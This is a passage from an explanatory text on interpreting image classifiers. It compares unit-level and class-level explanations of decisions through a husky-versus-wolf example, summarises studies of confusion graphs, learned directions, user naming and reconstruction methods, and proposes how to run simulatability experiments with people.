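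Refitting suits a developer looking for errors. It takes hours rather than days, and the hidden layers stay the same, so existing names for units remain valid. About 20 to 40 units per class is a realistic aim for ImageNet. The developer should then test any suspicious link in the original classifier, as with the toxic comments.

Retraining makes most sense for a new classifier, especially one with many similar classes that people will need to tell apart. QPM's 0/1 links make those classes much simpler to compare than a refit does. If a suitable vision model is available, training a small network on top of it takes less compute than training everything, but the results for the original DINO are a reason to try this on a small scale first. With either approach, developers should compare accuracy class by class with a dense classifier trained on the same data, and they can give more units to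 a class that loses too much accuracy.

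## Explaining by class rather than by unit, and what tests with people show

After measuring the links and checking the units' names, we still have to choose whether to describe a decision by the units that were active or by the classes they supported. Each description leaves something out, and only experiments can show which one people understand better.

### One decision in two wordings

For the photograph of the dog in the snow, suppose tests have confirmed that unit 1 responds to snow and unit 2 to trees. Unit 3 has no confirmed name, and unit 4 is inactive. Here are two explanations of the answer "husky":

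- By unit: "The snow unit was strongly active, the tree unit was weakly active, and an unnamed unit was moderately active."
- By class: "The last hidden layer supported husky and wolf almost equally and opposed truck. Husky won narrowly."

Both are true. A reader might guess from the first that snow counts towards husky, but not that it also counts towards wolf or that trees count against husky. The second identifies the main rival and shows how close the decision was, but it leaves out snow. Someone who knows what huskies look like would probably assume the classifier had recognised the ears or face.

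The class wording can also fit decisions that rest on different evidence. Suppose a second photograph, with no snow, produces activations of 0, 0.5, 7.4 and 0.6. The logits are again 2.5 for husky and 2.4 for wolf, with truck far behind at −0.83, so the class wording would be the same for both photographs. The differences between the contributions to husky and wolf show what changed:

| Husky minus wolf | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
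|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with snow | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Photograph without snow | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A combined wording for the first photograph might be: "The classifier narrowly chose husky over wolf. Snow favoured husky slightly more than trees favoured wolf, and without the snow unit the answer would have been wolf." This is hardly longer than the other two wordings, and it explains why husky won. Only two units need names, because unit 3 doesn't affect the comparison.

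### Are classes easier to follow?

One argument for explaining decisions by class rather than by unit is that there are often far fewer relevant classes than units. This is true of the heart model and the ADE20K scene network, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has only about twice as many last-layer units as classes, and a QPM has fewer units than classes. The argument is stronger for single decisions by dense classifiers, where hundreds of units may contribute but usually only two or three classes are plausible.

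People also already know many class names, whereas they have to learn and trust a unit's name. But "trichoblastoma" means little to most patients, and many people couldn't picture an Appenzeller, one of ImageNet's dog breeds. HINT links units to broader categories such as "dog", which could help with unfamiliar breeds. A familiar name such as "husky" can also mislead, because people may assume that the classifier recognises huskies the same way they do.

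The third argument is that many units have no clean name. In each network studied with concept induction, more than half of the units lacked a name that passed both checks. We can still say which classes an unnamed unit supports, since that requires only its weights and activations. This makes the explanation more complete, but the reader still doesn't know what the unit responds to.

Finally, people often want to know why the classifier chose one class over another. That is a good reason to compare classes, but the comparison can still include the units. The table above compares husky with wolf unit by unit, and the combined wording explains the choice better than the class wording does.

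### What class names can hide

The explanation "The classifier chose husky because the husky units fired" is circular if "husky units" means units with positive weights to husky. Some of those units will nearly always be active when the answer is husky, whether the classifier recognises huskies by their faces or by the snow around them.

Mentioning other classes can make the explanation informative. If a unit supports husky, wolf, ski resort and snowplough, a reader can guess from the last three that the unit has something to do with snow, though the guess needs testing.

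A class name can also hide parts or shortcuts that several classes share. The watermark channel that Achtibat and colleagues found supports the classes safe, whistle, mop and can opener, so calling it a "safe unit" would hide the shortcut. An analyst who saw all of these classes listed would at least wonder what they have in common. A class-level explanation is therefore most likely to hide a shortcut when it names only the winning class.

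The last objection is that a short explanation can omit whatever decided the case. This is true, but it is equally true of short lists of units, as with the dense film-review classifier. For the photograph with snow, listing only unit 1 would leave out the −0.5 from unit 2, which is five times husky's lead.

We can check for such omissions in the last hidden layer. We add up the absolute contributions of the omitted units to the difference between the two classes' scores, along with any difference between the biases. If the total is smaller than the winning class's lead, the omitted parts could not have reversed the result. If it is larger, the explanation should include more units or state how much it leaves out. Dense classifiers will often fail this test because many small contributions can add up to more than the lead.

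### Reading a whole layer by class

A class-level description can cover a whole layer without naming any of its units. GRAPHIC, which Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, developed for this purpose, shows which classes are hard to tell apart at each stage of a network:

1. Record a hidden layer's activations on part of the training images.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the network's final answers from those activations.
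3. Run the linear classifier on other images, and record how often it assigns images of each class to every other class.
4. Draw a graph with one point per class. An arrow from class A to class B shows the share of A's images that the linear classifier assigns to B.
5. Group the classes that it confuses with one another more often than chance would suggest.

For example, if the linear classifier assigns 12 of 100 flatfish images to "man" but 1 of 100 images of men to "flatfish", the arrow from flatfish to man has a weight of 0.12 and the reverse arrow has 0.01.

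Fröhlich and colleagues found a one-way confusion of this kind in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In an early layer, the linear classifier often misclassified flatfish as men but not the reverse, probably because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. The graph revealed the suspicious pair of classes, but someone had to look at the photographs to find the shortcut.

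In the last layer, the network often confused maples with oaks. Most maples in the collection have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most oaks are green. Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured five photographs of each tree. The network then correctly classified one maple that it had previously classified as an oak, and it gave all the recoloured oaks a lower probability of being oaks. Ten photographs is a small sample, but recolouring them gives better evidence that the network relies on colour than the confusion alone does.

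As with HINT, the added linear classifiers play no part in the network's decisions, although training them on the network's answers makes them behave more like it. The graphs don't show which units are responsible either. We could use a linear classifier's weights to find candidate units, then test those units by removing them from the original network.

Fröhlich and colleagues also asked 31 people to label photographs of men, women, boys, girls and babies, because the network often confused these classes. People made fewer errors than the network but had similar trouble with boys, girls and babies. This supports the view that some of the confusion comes from ambiguous photographs and labels. The participants only labelled photographs, so the test doesn't show whether the graphs help anyone understand the classifier.

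### Single units against mixtures of units

If single units are hard to understand, we could explain mixtures of units instead of explaining by class. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single units with learned directions, which are fixed mixtures of the units in a layer. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments, and 392 of them passed the attention checks and met the other requirements.

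Each participant saw either 40 units or 40 directions. For each one, nine images that strongly activated it appeared on the right of the screen, and nine contrasting images appeared on the left. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the group on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

To find a direction to compare with each unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that most activated the unit. They factored the whole layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative patterns and kept the pattern that was strongest on the most images. They did this for 80 units in each network.

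| Experiment | Network | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Similar classes on both sides | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Similar classes on both sides | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues tried to correct a flaw in the original task. If the right side showed only fish and the left side only dogs, participants could choose the new fish without noticing that the unit responded to scales. The researchers therefore picked contrasting images from the same or related classes. The directions kept their advantage, so it doesn't seem to come from this shortcut, although the researchers say the correction was only partly successful. The flaw also shows how easily people can use their knowledge of classes to pass a test meant to measure their understanding of units.

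In the second experiment, directions clearly reduced participants' error rate, from about 24% to 15%, but participants also did well with single units. The comparison somewhat favours directions. If a unit responds to three things, the chosen direction may cover only the most common one, so a participant can recognise it easily without learning about the other two. Colin and colleagues tested only strongly activating images, which account for a small part of what many units do.

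The directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers, where links to classes are also easier to measure. In the last hidden layer, we can calculate a direction's weight to each class from the weights of its units. For instance, a direction made of 0.8 of unit 1 and 0.6 of unit 3 has a weight of 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.14 to husky and 0.90 to wolf. The directions' contributions add up to the logit as before, except for the contribution of any part of the activations that the directions don't reproduce.

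Using gradient times activation, Colin and colleagues found that the directions mattered at least as much to the networks' outputs as the units did. Participants identified what a unit or direction responds to without learning how it affects the output, so the experiments can't show whether explanations in terms of classes are easier to follow than explanations in terms of units or directions.

### Letting people choose the names

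In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), five people invented the names themselves. The original network recognised 200 bird species and had 4,096 units in the layer under study. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small additional network to reproduce the species' score from only five new features. These small networks matched the original's accuracy on 11 species and were slightly more accurate on the other.

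For each photograph, the researchers kept the fewest features that supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence, usually one to three. They made a heatmap for each feature. The five participants sorted the heatmaps into groups and named the groups, and could leave out any heatmap that made no sense to them.

For most species, participants left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, and they mostly agreed on which ones. Some heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear background, which may indicate a problem with the classifier. Most photographs had at least one named region, but for most participants, fewer than half of the photographs had every important region named.

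Reducing thousands of units to five features per species made the explanations shorter but did not give each feature a single meaning. Features and names did not match one to one, and on average only about half of the named heatmaps belonged to the most common group for their feature.

Participants grouped the heatmaps in similar ways. When each group could match only one group from another participant, 78% of the heatmaps that both had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when a broad group could match several narrower ones. The names participants chose varied more, and one might write "eye" where another wrote "head", so an explanation may need to show the highlighted region as well as its name.

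The names can also be combined to summarize a class. Using one participant's names, "eye" alone explained 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs, and "eye" and "close wing" together explained 57% of the Laysan albatross photographs. Such a summary uses both levels, since it describes a class by the few features the classifier uses. A bird expert might then ask whether the eye is enough to identify a vireo.

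But the summaries leave out negative evidence, so they can't show what counted against a species. They also describe the small additional network, not the original. *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, used two recognition tasks. Participants again agreed substantially, and a few of their concepts were enough to explain the decisions. Agreement on names is useful, but it doesn't show that the names help people predict what the classifier will do.

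### Studies without a comparison group

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that lets people move between a single image, a class and the whole model. It cuts up images of each class, groups similar pieces into concepts, and finds a direction in a hidden layer for each concept. A concept's influence on a class is the share of the class's images for which moving the activations in that direction would raise the class score. The tool then groups related concepts from different classes, so people can see, for example, that huskies and wolves share a snowy background.

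Huang and colleagues tested it on ten people who were not experts in deep learning, nine of them computer science graduate students. Sessions averaged 86 minutes. Participants examined classes on which the model did well or badly, compared pairs such as Eskimo dog and Siberian husky, and looked for concepts shared by seven kinds of vehicle. Then they explored the model freely.

The participants mostly rated the tool highly, and some noticed that photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. They found these errors in the view of individual images, which participants used more than Huang and colleagues had expected. This is a practical reason to offer more than class-level explanations.

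Participants also asked questions that the tool couldn't answer. One wondered why the concepts for "cab" all had a negative influence on photographs that the model still classified correctly. A possible reason is that those concepts lowered the scores of other classes even more. The influence score measures how often a concept helps, not how much, so a concept that helps slightly in every image gets the highest possible score. Showing the difference in logits between classes would have made such cases easier to explain.

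Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, avoid naming units. Their method, ClaDec, trains a decoder to reconstruct the original image from a layer's activations. If the reconstruction lacks a detail, the classifier may have discarded it. The decoder also loses some detail, so they compare the reconstruction with one from a similar network trained only to reconstruct images.

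The method can also show which classes a group of units can distinguish, without naming any unit. When Schneider and Vlachos reconstructed clothing images from about 2% of the units in the last convolutional layer, some classes were still recognisable. Others came out as a faint mixture, such as a sneaker overlaid on a pair of trousers. However, the classifier may not use all the information that the decoder finds.

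The researchers showed 59 people, most of whom knew little about deep learning, an original clothing image beside its reconstruction. Each person described what the classifier had kept or lost in five such pairs. The researchers judged 98% of the 295 answers valid. Participants mentioned overall shape in 66% of answers, colour or grey tone in 29% and texture in 24%, but the instructions had used those terms as examples.

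Participants can evidently describe the differences between two pictures, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether they learned anything about the classifier. Reconstructions from an untrained network would have made a good control, because Schneider and Vlachos found that these also lose detail, and participants might have described the missing parts just as fluently.

### Comparing the two wordings directly

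No published experiment seems to have given some people class-level explanations and others unit-level explanations of the same decisions, though one would not be hard to run. The case for class-level wording therefore rests on plausible arguments and on studies of other questions. For instance, the crowd workers who predicted a sparse classifier's choices saw pictures of its units and never learned the class name.

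The most useful task to give people is predicting the classifier's output on new inputs, which measures simulatability. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) calls the person a meta-predictor, because they try to predict what a predictor will do. Asking people to identify the animal would measure a different skill, since someone could recognise huskies very well without knowing when the classifier will get them wrong.

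*ConSim* (2025) divides such a test into three phases. Participants first learn about the task and see a general explanation of the classifier. They then study examples with the classifier's answers, and finally predict its answers on new examples. They get no explanations in the final phase, because these could reveal the answer. This matters especially for class-level wording, since anyone told that "the husky units were strongly active" could predict "husky" without understanding how the classifier works.

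For the husky and wolf classifier, we could assign participants at random to these groups:

- No explanation, only example photographs with the classifier's answers
- The unit wording
- The class wording
- The combined wording
- A deliberately wrong version of the combined wording, which claims that snow favours wolf and trees favour husky

All groups should see the same examples, and the explanations should be about equally long. The group without an explanation shows how much people can work out from the examples alone. If the wrong explanation helps as much as the correct one, any benefit probably comes from having something to read or from paying closer attention. A sixth group could get the circular wording, and it should do no better than the group with no explanation.

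*ProDG* (2026) includes a simpler version of the wrong-explanation control. Participants saw two explanations, one built from the classes that an image activated most and one from random classes, and chose the one that better matched the image. On ImageNet, they did significantly better than chance. But people can match an explanation to a picture by recognising the object, so this doesn't show that the explanation helps them predict the classifier's decisions.

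The test photographs need careful selection for the same reason. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who identifies every animal correctly will predict 90% of the classifier's answers. In the experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the classifier was therefore right on exactly half of the images. Identifying the true class then gives a score of only 50%, and a higher score requires some understanding of the classifier.

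We should also include photographs for which the wordings would lead people to different predictions, such as huskies on grass and wolves in snow. People who read about the snow unit can make a specific prediction based on the background, which people who read only that husky and wolf are close rivals have no reason to think matters. If the class group does as well as the combined group on ordinary photographs but worse on these, class names are helping people use what they already know about dogs without teaching them how the classifier works.

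Tests with people need to measure accuracy, liking and trust separately. In Hase and Bansal (2020), *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people used explanations from five methods to predict the outputs of classifiers for text and tables. Only two methods clearly improved people's predictions, each in only some of the tests, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't indicate which ones would help.

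To measure trust, we can ask participants whether they would accept each of the classifier's answers before they learn whether it was right. A good explanation should make them accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation has only made the classifier more persuasive. Comparing the correct and wrong explanations is especially useful here, because equal trust in both would mean that people can't tell which is correct.

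The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes unit-level explanations as suited to researchers and developers, so the right participants are hard to recruit. Developers might do better with the unit wording and patients with the class wording, so combining their results could hide a benefit to either group. Finding a faulty link would be a useful second task for developers.

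The experiment would need about 350 independent answers per group to detect an increase in accuracy from 60% to 70% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection). Answers from the same person are not independent, so the real number is higher. Colin and colleagues planned for at least 60 participants per group. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average to judge just two learned features, so it makes sense to divide the units among participants.

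Language models are a cheaper substitute for people, and *ConSim* uses them in its experiments. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanations, for instance if a model already knows enough about the task to guess the answers. Language models are still useful for finding confusing instructions or test items that are too easy before recruiting anyone. Tests with language models need the groups with no explanation and with a wrong explanation as much as tests with people do, since a model that scores equally well in every group isn't using the explanations.
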